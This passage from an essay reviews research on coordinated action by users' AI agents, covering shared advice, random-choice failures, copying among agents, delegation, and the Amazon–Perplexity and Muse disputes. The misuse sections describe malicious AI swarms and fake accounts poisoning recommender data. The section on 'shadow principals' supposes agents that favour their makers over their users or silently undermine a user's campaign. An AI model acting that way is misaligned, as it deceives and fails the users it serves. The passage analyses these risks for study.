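Everyone does better than −4, but the large company's clients gain 1.7 and the others gain 3.6. In the joining condition, γ is about 2.1. The shared adviser has produced cooperation but hasn't ended free riding, because people now gain by using the other company's model. If enough clients switched, telling everyone to cooperate would no longer be the large company's best policy. Shaki and colleagues keep each company's share of clients fixed and leave switching to future work.

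Their main result for a single round is that shared advice matters only if some company advises more than one side of the same interaction. Suppose one company's model advises every buyer and another's advises every seller. Neither company can then influence the people its own clients meet, so the possible outcomes are the same as if everyone decided alone. A campaign among freelancers is different because their choices affect one another and one model could advise many of them. In theory, a widely used model could therefore overcome free riding among them.

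A large share of clients can be an advantage or a disadvantage, depending on the game. In a game that rewards players for choosing what the majority chooses, the larger company's clients do better. In a ten-player game where only groups of exactly four win, a company that advises four players does better for its clients than one that advises five.

More outcomes are possible when the companies interact repeatedly. Shaki and colleagues prove that patient companies can sustain almost any achievable outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure if all the others worked against it. Such results, known as folk theorems, usually rely on the threat of punishment, but here the companies see only what people did and not whose advice they followed, so they don't know whom to punish.

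The proof solves this with random tests. The companies take turns under review, and the one under review occasionally gives its clients an unexpected instruction at times only it knows. If another company is cheating, its cheating will eventually coincide with a test. The combined change will then be larger than the company under review could have caused alone, which clears that company, and the review moves to the next one. A company that cheats during its own review causes more deviations than the tests should, and the others punish it for a set time.

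This shows what could happen and is not a prediction. The theorem covers both good and bad outcomes for the public, and it requires the companies to know one another's shares of clients. Shaki and colleagues describe the work as theoretical and say it makes no empirical claim about current systems.

Their assumption about what the companies want also conflicts with the idea of an agent that advocates for its user. The large company's model gets good results by advising every client to cooperate, although any one client would do better by defecting. An agent that acted only in its own user's interest would advise that user to defect. Strict loyalty to each user therefore brings back the free-rider problem, unless users choose to bind their agents to a joint plan.

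### When members should act differently

The drivers who could raise their pay by working in shifts need a way to have only some members work at any time. Each agent could decide at random whether its driver works, but agents given the same information may all make the same "random" choice.

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, tested this with groups of four agents that could not communicate. Each agent chose whether to take part in an activity, and the group was supposed to get as close as possible to one third taking part. The group's loss was

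(f − 1/3)²,

where f is the fraction that took part. If each agent had decided independently with a probability of one third, the average loss would have been 0.056.

The prompts included an identifier, a long code like those software uses to label records. When each agent had its own random identifier, groups using GPT-6 Sol or Gemini 3.8 Flash did about as well as if their agents had chosen independently. When all four agents saw the same identifier, 91% of the GPT groups and 88% of the Gemini groups were unanimous, compared with about 20% expected by chance. The average loss rose to about 0.2, higher than the 0.11 it would have been if nobody had ever taken part.

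Tests of single agents explain the result. These models tended to read the identifier as a number and take part if it fell in the lowest third of the possible range. That works when the identifiers are random and different, but agents with the same identifier make the same decision. It also fails with a common type of identifier that begins with the time of its creation. Any created in 2026 is a low number in the range, so more than 90% of the agents took part, even though each had a different identifier.

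Telling the agents to choose at random and independently reduced the problem, but with a shared identifier, 61% of the GPT groups and 69% of the Gemini groups were still unanimous. Mixing models from several companies might not help much, since GPT-6 Sol and the Gemini models matched on more than 90% of answers when given the same identifiers.

A shared campaign number could therefore send every driver out on the same shift. To avoid this, an organiser should let ordinary software draw a random number for each agent or assign the shifts, and leave the agents to carry them out. The models reliably followed a random number when they received one. In all 768 cases in the group experiment, agents with their own random numbers took part exactly when the number was below one third.

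### How agents on a wiki copied one another

Agents can also settle on a common practice by copying what they see. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, studied AI agents that left notes for one another on a small public wiki, mostly in June 2026. They analysed 5,929 edits under 1,201 usernames, each representing roughly one agent. Each agent worked for only an hour or two and remembered nothing afterwards, so anything that lasted had to be on the wiki.

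A new agent had to decide where to write, what to call itself and how to word its message. For all three choices, the probability of picking an option was roughly that option's share of what the agent could see. For example, if a page accounted for a fifth of the latest 100 edits, about a fifth of new arrivals who joined an existing page chose that one. Once a page had a few authors, additional authors made little difference to its chance of being chosen.

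The agents could choose any usernames, but they built them from only 256 different pieces, such as "Agent", "Research" and "Scout". De Marzo and colleagues reproduced this with a simulation in which each new name has three pieces. The simulation copies each piece from one of the last 30 names with a probability of 93%, and otherwise creates a new one. It produced 252 different pieces, and the most common one appeared in 477 names, compared with 432 on the wiki.

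For wording, they studied 17 cases in which agents used two competing forms, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth round of a task. If ρ is the share of form A in what an agent sees, the probability that it writes A is

P(A | ρ) = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B)ρ.

Here μ_A is the probability that an agent writes A when it sees only B, and μ_B is the reverse. Both represent the agent's own habits. Their sum averaged 0.09 for terms the agents had invented on the wiki, 0.23 for near-synonyms and 0.28 for typography, such as capital letters.

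When most examples on the page used one form and most of the recent examples elsewhere used the other, agents followed the page 72% of the time. As a result, each page was fairly consistent, but conventions differed between pages. A simulation based on the formula reproduced most of this difference.

Copying explains how these agents came to write alike, but De Marzo and colleagues could not see what each agent had read, so they inferred it from what was visible on the wiki at the time. The agents also all came from OpenAI, and agents from several companies might copy less consistently.

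An organiser may be able to spread a convention with just a well-placed page, without access to anyone's agent. The formula also suggests which conventions would last. As a rough illustration, if each wave of agents sees only what the previous wave wrote, a planted form's lead over its natural level shrinks by a fraction μ_A + μ_B each time. After ten waves, an invented term would keep about 39% of its lead and a typographic habit about 4%. Among agents that merely imitate one another, a made-up word might therefore spread better than the freelancers' dash, which is typographic. The dash would presumably do better among agents explicitly instructed to insert it.

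The method is also unreliable because influence is so easy to gain. Whoever writes first, or while the wiki is quiet, can set the convention for later arrivals, even if it is a bad one. A rival could displace the group's signal by writing more often.

### Whether delegation helps users

Even an agent that carries out a plan perfectly is useful only if people let it act and benefit when they do. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, tested both conditions in a bargaining game with 243 people. The players, in groups of three, traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each of them. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same language model:

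- An advisor suggested a move, which the player could accept or change.
- A coach commented on a move that the player had already planned.
- A delegate made the move itself, and the player could not veto it.

Players could also ignore the help and make their own moves. Zhu and colleagues measured success by the share of the greatest possible total gain that each group achieved. Groups without AI had achieved 53.7% in an earlier study. Access to the delegate raised that share by 8.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the coach and 0.6 for the advisor.

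The result for the delegate is promising but uncertain. It was statistically significant on its own (p = 0.03), but not after correction for three comparisons (p = 0.10). The benefit to individual players was also too small to distinguish from chance.

Delegation seemed to help people who didn't use it. In games with the delegate, players who never let it make an offer scored 0.218 on average, compared with 0.201 for those who did and 0.179 for players in the earlier study without AI. The delegate tended to propose larger trades that benefited the recipient. If these differences are real, non-users gained about 1.8 times as much as users, so delegation has its own free-rider problem. But players chose whether to delegate, and those who didn't may have been better at the game.

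Most people did not want to give up control. When asked which kind of help they would choose in future, 44% picked the advisor, 19% the delegate, 15% the coach and 21% none. The researchers had not told them that the model played better than people usually do, so some of this reluctance may reflect doubts about its ability.

These choices cast doubt on the assumed follow-through rate of 95%. When the delegate was available, players let it make 48.5% of their offers. When the advisor was available, they asked for help on 54.9% of offers and sent its suggestion unchanged 70.6% of the time, so about 39% of all offers were the model's own. If a campaign's recruits delegated as rarely as the players did, it would need about 20,400 recruits instead of 10,400.

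However, a campaign could ask people for permission once, whereas players in the game were asked at every turn. People who agreed to a standing instruction might well follow through at a much higher rate. An agent that sought approval for each change would lose much of this advantage.

Outside the laboratory, sellers can also respond to agents. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) analyses a market in which shoppers use an AI assistant and sellers adjust their prices. The assistant can make consumers as a whole better or worse off, depending on which products the platform sells. In one case both consumers and the platform gain overall, but some shoppers lose, partly because some prices rise. Shahidi and colleagues argue more generally that a market can produce a poor result even if everyone in it has good reason to use an agent.

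### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested whether agents belonging to different users can jointly change a provider's trained model. In the closest work, *AgentRecommender* (Sato, 2026), an agent avoids the provider's model altogether and builds a recommender for one user according to that user's wishes. This may give the user better recommendations, but the platform's own system stays the same for everyone else.

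The software organisers would need has also received little attention. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), which includes the research on fans and playlists, leaves to future work an app that would organise members and give them the information they need.

The case for agents therefore rests on inference. The best-supported part is that altered training data, such as a résumé with an added dash, would have the same effect whether a freelancer, an agent or a researcher's script made the change. Agents could probably make such changes, since they already do harder things on websites. There is much less evidence that thousands of people would authorise them to do so, or that agents with different owners and instructions would keep to one plan.

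Recommenders pose a further problem because they learn from behaviour over time. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) examines Moltbook, a Reddit-style discussion site for AI agents. It starts from the premise that people's interests change slowly, while an agent usually remembers nothing between sessions and may have no lasting preferences for a recommender to learn. An agent that adds one song to its owner's playlist leaves the owner's other choices in place, but one that does all its owner's listening or browsing might produce data that the provider's model learns from differently. Results from human playlists might then no longer apply.

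Researchers could run a direct test without a real streaming service. They could recruit people who have their own agents, ask them to authorise one change to a copy of a playlist, and train a public recommender on the results. Dividing the number of playlists that changed correctly by the number of people who agreed would give a measured rate to replace the assumed 95%.

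## Misuse: fake groups, harm to outsiders and agents that serve their makers

A trial like that would measure how many people let their agents carry out a plan. Someone who owns all the agents doesn't need anyone else to agree, and the methods work whatever the plan is for. Even a real group can gain at the expense of outsiders, and its members' agents may serve the companies that made them.

### One operator with many agents

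Older networks of fake accounts were fairly easy to spot because they posted the same text at the same time. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to remove this weakness. One operator could run thousands of personas, each with its own memory and style. The personas could pursue a common goal in different words and adapt to the responses they get.

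Such operations may still be rare. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) concludes that the components are emerging, but that nobody has yet shown fully autonomous swarms to be widely deployed. Cruder fakes are already common in at least one public registry, where AI agents collect feedback that others can use to judge them. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) attributes 96.3% of the feedback on one of the registry's host blockchains to fake identities. On another, it flags 92.6%, and the rate is the same for feedback said to include proof of payment. Anyone can make that claim for free, so it doesn't help to identify real customers.

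Fake accounts don't necessarily influence people. Schroeder and colleagues cite research on Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and the researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. But a campaign aimed at an AI model doesn't need human readers. In one case of training-time action by a fake group, the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that the programs that gather AI training data will find them.

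### How far fake activity spreads in a recommender

*CoSimRec* (Li, Shao and Lyu, 2026) simulated coordinated accounts promoting content while the recommender kept learning from the results. Each run had 200 simulated users, some of them coordinated, and 1,000 items, 40 of which the coordinated accounts promoted. In each of 30 rounds, the coordinated accounts acted first, then the recommender showed ten items to every ordinary user, whose responses influenced the next round.

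The main measure was the share of places in ordinary users' lists that went to promoted items. Li and colleagues subtracted the share in an otherwise identical run without a campaign. These are the average increases over ten runs with the more intensive of two campaigns, in percentage points:

| Data used to set up the simulation | Random recommendations | Most popular items | Popularity combined with personal taste and other signals |
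|---|---|---|---|
| News (MIND) | 0.0 | 2.6 | 8.4 |
| Films (MovieLens) | 0.0 | 14.1 | 15.6 |
| Music (LastFM) | 0.0 | 47.0 | 39.4 |

In the most extreme case, 1,120 coordinated interactions gave the promoted music almost half of all recommendation places, or up to 25 additional appearances per interaction. The campaign could not influence the random recommender, which did not use behaviour data.

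The campaign often failed with LightGCN, a recommender that learns from the network linking users to the items they choose. In a test with nine films, each promoted separately, fake profiles had essentially no effect below 20% of the user base and a tiny effect at 20%. At 25%, the promoted film gained about 3.5% of all places in the recommendation lists, a larger effect than it seems because a film can fill only one place in each list. The profiles also had to include popular films, which connected the promoted film to ordinary viewers. Profiles that contained only the promoted film had almost no effect, even at 30%.

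Raising a film's rank was much easier than getting it into users' top 20s. On a smaller collection, fake profiles at a rate of 5% raised an obscure film by about 1,250 places but didn't get it into anyone's top 20. At a rate of 20%, the film appeared in 97% of the top 20s. The recommender's accuracy barely changed, so a provider that monitored only accuracy would have missed the campaign.

These percentages are far higher than the 0.02% of playlists that was enough to promote a song in 2024, partly because success was measured differently. Those playlists got the song into 0.46% of the recommender's 50-song lists, which would round to zero on Li and colleagues' measure. That recommender also learned from the order of songs, which let fans avoid competing data. A faker with few accounts would probably do better against that kind of system.

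The simulation had a small population, and a formula, not real people, generated the users' responses. When Li and colleagues increased the population to as many as 1,000 but kept the campaign the same size, the campaign's effect on the music recommenders shrank. But an operator with enough money could add accounts as the platform grew.

### Agents that know their teammates

Running many agents might seem to require detailed instructions for each of them. Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, found that very little instruction was enough. They simulated a social network in which some agents promoted a political candidate and a hashtag, while others played ordinary users with profiles based on real Twitter accounts. The main experiment had 50 agents and 50 rounds, and the researchers ran it ten times for each of three conditions:

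| | Agents know only the goal | Agents also know their teammates | Agents also agree on a strategy every five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign agents' re-shares that went to teammates | 83% | 96% | 95% |
| Original posts that included the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |
| Re-shares by ordinary users per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |

Agents given only a list of their teammates supported one another about as much as agents that planned together. Joint planning did more to spread the hashtag, but neither the list nor the planning brought the campaign a more diverse audience or more comments from ordinary users.

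The simulation had no moderators and an unusually high proportion of campaign agents (a fifth in a larger, 500-agent run). The main results come from one language model, and smaller models often failed to write suitable content. The comparison between conditions is therefore more reliable than any estimate of what a real campaign could achieve.

In the first condition, agents knew only the goal, not who their teammates were, but they still wrote very similar posts. Their average similarity was 0.86 on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.63 for ordinary users. If a thousand honest freelancers gave the same instruction to the same brand of agent, a detector might well mistake them for one operator with a thousand accounts.

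### Telling a real group from a fake one

Behaviour is a poor test of whether a group is real. In Li and colleagues' simulation, penalising synchronised activity reduced the campaign's reach in every setting. But they warn that fans, civic movements and people responding to an emergency also act at the same time, so they recommend further checks rather than automatic suppression. Schroeder and colleagues say that operators could also train their agents to imitate the patterns of a genuine grassroots campaign.

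A more direct test is whether the accounts belong to different people. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital credential that proves its holder is a person without revealing who they are. An issuer gives each person at most one credential. The holder appears under a different pseudonym on each service, so a service can recognise a returning user but can't link them to their accounts on other services, even with the issuer's help.

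Agents need such a link to a person because they can't be counted like people. An operator can duplicate an agent at almost no cost (*Toward Web 4.0*, 2026). *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends binding each agent to its owner so that others can see when several agents share an owner. Combined with Adler and colleagues' pseudonyms, this could let a marketplace see that 40 agents belong to one unknown person without learning what else that person does online.

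Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, describes how this might work with the digital identity wallets that EU states must offer by December 2026. A person's wallet shows their state-issued credential to an issuer, which signs a limited number of tokens without seeing them. The person's browser or agent then spends a token at each website it visits. The site learns only that a person vouches for the visitor. If a site accepts several issuers, and issuer i gives each person kᵢ tokens per period, one person can appear there as at most

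N ≤ k₁ + k₂ + … + kₘ

visitors in that period. Suppose a campaign needs 9,900 accounts to act in the same period. If a site accepts three issuers that each provide five tokens, an operator needs the tokens of at least 660 people. With one issuer and one token, the operator needs 9,900 people, just as a real group does.

The operator could still pay people for their tokens, and the site can't distinguish a sold token from one that someone has given to their own agent. People have already rented out their accounts on Idena, an earlier system that tested whether users were human. The limit also doesn't work with today's EU wallets, because users can delete their pseudonym at an issuer and create another.

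Each way of proving personhood gives someone information or power. World, a private company that scans people's irises, reports about 18 million verified users. Singal (2026) reports in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* that the company has extended its tools to verifying AI agents. Its method depends on biometric data and a single operator. In Porcelli's design, a state that ran an issuer could learn who held tokens and how often they got new ones, but not which sites they visited. Schroeder and colleagues add that millions of people have no identification and that dissidents may need to stay anonymous. Delivery drivers would give up less, since they already have to identify themselves to be paid.

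Checking that each member is a distinct person doesn't show that they consented to the campaign, because an account may be hijacked or an agent's owner may never have heard of the plan. Organisers could ask each member to sign the specific plan, but a company might use the list of signatures to close participants' accounts. An independent auditor could check the list and publish only the number of members, if the members trusted the auditor.

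Another test is whether a group discloses what it is doing. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that personal AI could broaden civic participation if people use it openly and without impersonating anyone. A group could announce its aim and method without naming its members. This would do little harm to their privacy but might ruin the plan. If the freelancers announced their dash, the marketplace could delete every dash before training. Drivers who refuse low offers would lose much less by announcing it, because the company can't delete their refusals.

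### Gains at other people's expense

A real group whose members all consent can still harm outsiders, because places in a ranking are limited. No artist lost much in the playlist experiment, but a group targeting one rival would concentrate the losses on that rival. In the film experiments in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, pushing films down appeared to be easier than promoting them. The researchers suggest that this is because a film can leave the top ten by falling only slightly, whereas most films must climb far to enter it.

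The same study also found that a large enough group can cancel another group's effect. In a test with résumés, adding a third group that wanted the same tag as one of the first two made the group it supported more successful and the other less so. A company that could pay for a supporting group, or invent one, would have an advantage over workers who had to recruit theirs.

Better agents could widen this gap. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, ask whether bargaining between agents will lead to an arms race that favours people with more computing power, data and skills. Schroeder and colleagues doubt that well-meaning groups could win such a contest on social media. Outrage spreads more easily than careful argument, and groups that want to stay honest can't use deception or impersonation.

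### When collective action is legitimate

Researchers who study attacks on machine learning usually call people who manipulate a system attackers and people who protect it defenders. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* objects that these terms imply the system is good for everyone and worth defending. People rejected by a biased hiring model, for example, might be justified in changing it. The paper doesn't claim that all collective action is beneficial, and it acknowledges that others could misuse its findings.

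Workers can also argue that the company has already changed the system to their disadvantage. *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* (Manchon et al., 2026) cites a study of 1.5 million Uber trips in Britain. After Uber introduced a new pricing algorithm in 2023, drivers' real hourly earnings fell from over £22 to just over £19, while passengers paid more. Uber said it did not recognise the figures. If they are right, drivers have a good reason to act together. But passengers were worse off too, and they pay higher fares when drivers log out to create a shortage.

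The strongest argument against these campaigns is that outsiders have no say in them. A provider answers, however imperfectly, to customers, regulators and courts, while a secret group answers only to its members. A principle that allows sympathetic groups to manipulate a ranking also allows unsympathetic groups to do so.

Consent, honest data and effects on others separate the cases better than the group's intentions do:

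| Action | Do participants consent? | Are the data honest? | Who may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers refuse orders under $7 | Yes | Yes, they really refuse them | The company, and customers whose food is late |
| Drivers log out to raise prices | Yes | No, the shortage is staged | Passengers |
| Fans add a new song to their playlists | Yes | Yes, if they want it there | Other artists, slightly |
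| Freelancers add a dash and keep their true tags | Yes | Partly, since the dash means nothing | Qualified freelancers without the dash |
| Freelancers add a dash and claim a false tag | Yes | No | Clients and qualified freelancers |
| One operator runs a thousand fake fans | There are no fans to ask | No | Other artists and listeners |

Requiring consent rules out the fake fans but none of the other cases. Honesty is a more useful test, because people are generally entitled to refuse work or choose their own music, even if an algorithm makes inferences from those choices. But honesty can't be an absolute requirement. Nightshade deliberately misleads image models, but it mainly affects companies that take artists' pictures without permission. Deception is easier to defend when the people it harms could avoid the harm by leaving others' work alone, an option the passengers didn't have.

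It is often unclear what counts as honest. Playlist owners don't promise that they like every song, but the recommender treats their playlists as if they did. Fans who add a song they have never heard aren't exactly lying, but they know that doing so will cause the system to mislead other listeners.

### Agreements on pay and prices

Some campaigns may be illegal even if they seem fair. Competition law generally forbids independent businesses from agreeing on prices, and self-employed drivers and freelancers may count as businesses. A joint refusal to deliver for less than $7 looks very much like an agreement on a minimum price.

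US law exempts workers' organising from these rules, but courts have long applied the exemption only to employees. In January 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the agencies that enforce competition law, announced that it would not challenge gig workers who acted together for better pay and conditions. The FTC (2025) argued that the exemption doesn't depend on whether a company formally classifies someone as a contractor.

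The commissioners passed the statement by three votes to two. Such statements do not change the law, according to the law firm McDermott's *Unpacking Biden’s Last-Minute Antitrust Worker Protections*. The Federalist Society's *Parting Shots* argues that the FTC's position contradicts Supreme Court decisions on independent fishermen, stitching workers and trial lawyers. The lawyers' case closely resembles #DeclineNow, because they had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until their fees went up. However, a federal appeals court has applied the exemption to jockeys who were independent contractors. PYMNTS's *Antitrust & Gig Workers* (2026) describes that ruling as a departure from the standard interpretation. American drivers therefore can't be sure that an organised refusal is lawful.

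The EU gives clearer protection to some of these workers. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, self-employed people count as "undertakings" and risk breaking the ban on anti-competitive agreements, but those in a position comparable to workers may negotiate together. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Union competition law to collective agreements* (2022) cover people who work alone and negotiate their working conditions with a company. Employment Law Worldview reports that under the draft, the Commission also would not intervene when such people were in a weak bargaining position, for example against a company with more than ten staff or a turnover above €2 million. Drivers who quietly instructed their agents to refuse low offers might find it harder to rely on the guidelines, which concern agreements that result from negotiations.

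Sellers who coordinate prices have a weaker claim to protection, and using shared software doesn't hide their agreement. When the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software landlords used to set rents, it treated the company as a party to the landlords' coordination. Manchon and co-authors report that a settlement proposed in November 2025 would stop RealPage from feeding its models competitors' current private data. A company whose agents advised thousands of competing sellers on prices could face a similar accusation, because the law is meant to prevent such sellers from cooperating on prices.

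### Agents with more than one master

All of this assumes that an agent does what its user wants. Stocker and Lehr question this using the principal-agent problem from economics, in which a principal, such as an employer, relies on an agent whose work they can't fully observe, so the agent can pursue other goals. Users are supposed to be the principals of their AI agents, but they rarely build them. An agent's behavior may also be shaped by its developer, the platform and advertisers, whom Stocker and Lehr call "shadow principals".

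Stocker and Lehr think divided loyalties are a worse problem in AI agents than in human ones, because users may believe they have exclusive control and have no way to discover that they don't. An agent could follow every instruction and still favour its maker in the choices the user left open. Expert users can build or customise their own agents, but everyone else has to take what a company offers. Users also come to trust a reliable agent, which makes them more vulnerable if it later changes. Their argument is about incentives, and Stocker and Lehr do not measure how often agents favour their makers.

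The largest technology companies have obvious incentives of this kind. Battelle argues that people should not use agents from Meta, Amazon, Apple or Google, because advertising drives these companies' product decisions. Agents don't look at ads, so a company that sells advertising has to find another way to profit from agents. Stocker and Lehr expect some advertisers to shift their spending from websites to AI development, where their influence would be harder to see.

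Meta says its advertising business will not use the data Muse collects, though Meta will use them to train its AI. Apple emphasises privacy. These assurances cover what happens to users' data but not whose interests the agent favours when it chooses. Meta still plans to charge businesses when Muse helps them make a sale, and a user who receives a short list of products can't see what the agent left out.

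An agent could likewise undermine a campaign to change Instagram's recommendations just by never mentioning it to users. The agent's maker might also learn of the campaign from data the agent collected. There is no evidence that Meta does either, but users would find it hard to tell if it did.

### Who sets the group's aims

A group that delegates its work may also lose control of what the work is for. In Orlando and colleagues' third condition, each agent proposed three strategies, and a separate coordinating agent combined these into five recommendations and sent them back to everyone. Humans had chosen the overall goal but did not choose or approve the strategies. A campaign for better pay that worked this way could start with refusing low offers and move on to staging shortages, without any member deciding to deceive passengers.

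When agents copy one another, as those on the public wiki did, outsiders have another way to redirect the group. Organisers could limit this by stating the aim, the permitted changes and an end date when people join, and by asking members again before changing any of these terms. But each new request would take members' time, and those who didn't answer would drop out. Ordinary software could enforce the limits without relying on an agent's judgement, for instance by letting the agent add one song to a playlist and nothing else.

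The maker of a popular agent could bypass the organisers. On the platform with a million users, about 26,000 would have Muse, and an update could make all these agents put the same mark in their users' data and attach the same label. If one user in a thousand already had the mark, the 2023 formula would guarantee the company about 96% success. Every account would belong to a different, real person and would pass any test of personhood, even though these people had not consented to the plan.

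## How providers respond

Even the maker of a popular agent could plant such a mark only if the marketplace let the agents in and trained on what they wrote. Providers control both access and training. They can also change what they tell agents, and sometimes they meet part of users' demands, by choice or because the law requires it.

### Filters and countermeasures

The marketplace could delete the freelancers' dash before training, give less weight to accounts that act at the same moment, or train with differential privacy. It could also rely less on data that users control, for instance by judging skills from completed jobs instead of résumés.

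YouTube's recommender had used clicks as a main signal, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails, so in about 2011 and 2012 the company switched to how long people watched. Longer viewing also brought in more advertising revenue, as Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026) point out in *Agentic AI*, and the company may have had both motives. The change wasn't aimed at organised users, but it means they have to spend far more time to promote a video, because they have to watch it rather than just click on it.

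Ad blockers have faced more direct countermeasures. They stop a browser from loading ads, using shared lists of advertising addresses that volunteers maintain. To find out who was blocking ads, some publishers placed bait on their pages, such as an element that the software would treat as an ad. About 6% to 7% of high-traffic sites used such detection. The volunteers then added rules to defeat the detectors.

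Google later changed Chrome itself with Manifest V3, a set of rules for extensions announced in 2019. Extensions can no longer inspect and cancel each network request as it happens. Instead, they have to submit a limited list of blocking rules in advance, which Chrome applies. Google cited security and speed as its reasons, and developers disagree about how much the change weakened blocking. Firefox kept the older system, so uBlock Origin still works fully there, but Chrome users who want the full version have to switch browsers.

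This history supports the view of Bogdan Kulynych, who helped to develop protective optimization technologies in 2018 and now argues in *Who Owns Robustness?* that the arms race favours the system's owner. The owner has everyone's data, decides when to retrain and can change the rules without warning. A group may learn of a countermeasure only when its plan stops working.

But a provider may have no reason to counter coordinated users, even if it could win the resulting arms race. The fans' song seldom displaced one that listeners wanted, and filtering it out would take work and might remove genuine playlists. In Fedorova and colleagues' model, the platform even benefits when users promote niche content.

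Companies have resisted campaigns that damaged their products or took their revenue. Melon stopped counting muted plays because they distorted its charts, and publishers fought ad blockers because ads paid for their sites. Drivers who want higher pay are likely to meet the same resistance, since the money has to come from the company or its customers. Kulynych's argument is therefore strong for disputes over money but weaker for campaigns that correct errors the provider also wants to fix. Even a harmless campaign can fail by accident. For example, a marketplace that removes unusual characters to clean its data would delete the freelancers' dash without knowing about their campaign.

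Kulynych proposes using the same technical tools for auditing. A program that looks for changes that would get a loan applicant accepted can also establish that no change the applicant could make would work. Kulynych's examples include a credit-scoring system that will inevitably reject a particular person and an organ transplant model that fails to give a patient priority however ill they become.

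An audit can be useful even if the provider's next update makes its findings out of date, because the auditors want an update that fixes the fault. But they need access to the model or a lot of queries, and someone with the power to act on the result. An audit would also do little for drivers whose pay formula works as the company intended.

### Amazon, Perplexity and Muse

A provider can avoid most of the contest with users' agents by blocking them, as Google did when it removed AdNauseam from the Chrome store. The main test of this approach in 2026 has been Amazon's attempt to exclude shopping agents.

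On November 4, 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a browser whose built-in assistant can shop for the user. PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* (2026) describes the suit as Amazon's first legal action against an AI company over such agents. Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping on someone's behalf and for refusing to stop, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a competing product that undermined its advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

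On March 9, 2026, Maxine Chesney, a federal judge in California, sided with Amazon and ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and destroy the data they had obtained there. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals put the order on hold before it took effect and set it aside on August 4.

The appeals court's reasoning depended on how Comet works, as WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating Amazon's site. Only the user's browser contacts Amazon. The court concluded that it is the user who accesses Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help, so Perplexity had probably not broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, or its California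 equivalent. The court added that a ruling for Amazon could have exposed users themselves to criminal liability. It also said that a ban "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On September 10, the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

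*Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that the appeals court sent the case back to the lower court for further proceedings. The appeals court also left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds. On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint that accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now relies on contract law instead of hacking law.

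Amazon began blocking Meta's AI assistant, Muse, less than two weeks after its launch. People who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that an "unauthorized AI agent" violated the conditions they had agreed to. Amazon had first asked Meta to remove the store from Muse, citing security, privacy and transparency, according to Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*.

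Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details, and that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages. It compared Muse to a food delivery app, which in its view should respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part. Meta had already said that Muse can't see users' passwords or payment methods because they are kept in secure storage.

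Advertising is another likely reason for the block. It earns Amazon $68.6 billion a year, nearly 10% of its revenue, and an agent could bypass the ads. *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* (Herrera, 2026) reported on November 25 that the two companies were negotiating, with ads and search results among the main issues. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that month that the company might admit outside agents if they offered a "fair exchange of value". The block was still in force, and it was unclear whether the companies would reach a deal. Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

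The August ruling gives some protection to agents that work through the user's own browser, at least in the western states that the Ninth Circuit covers. Agents have less protection if their maker's servers contact websites directly. This is an argument for running agents on users' own hardware, as Kapoor and colleagues proposed.

However, the ruling doesn't oblige any provider to admit agents. A freelance marketplace could forbid them in its terms and close the accounts of freelancers who use them. An agent that identifies itself is easy to block, but concealing it may break the terms its user accepted. A deal between Amazon and Meta might not help users much either, if Muse had to show them Amazon's ads in exchange for access.

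### What platforms tell agents

A provider that allows agents can still adapt to them. A platform has a reason to describe its products in whatever way makes them most attractive to an agent, whether or not the products suit the user. *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies whether users benefit from an agent that compares competing platforms when every platform can exaggerate.

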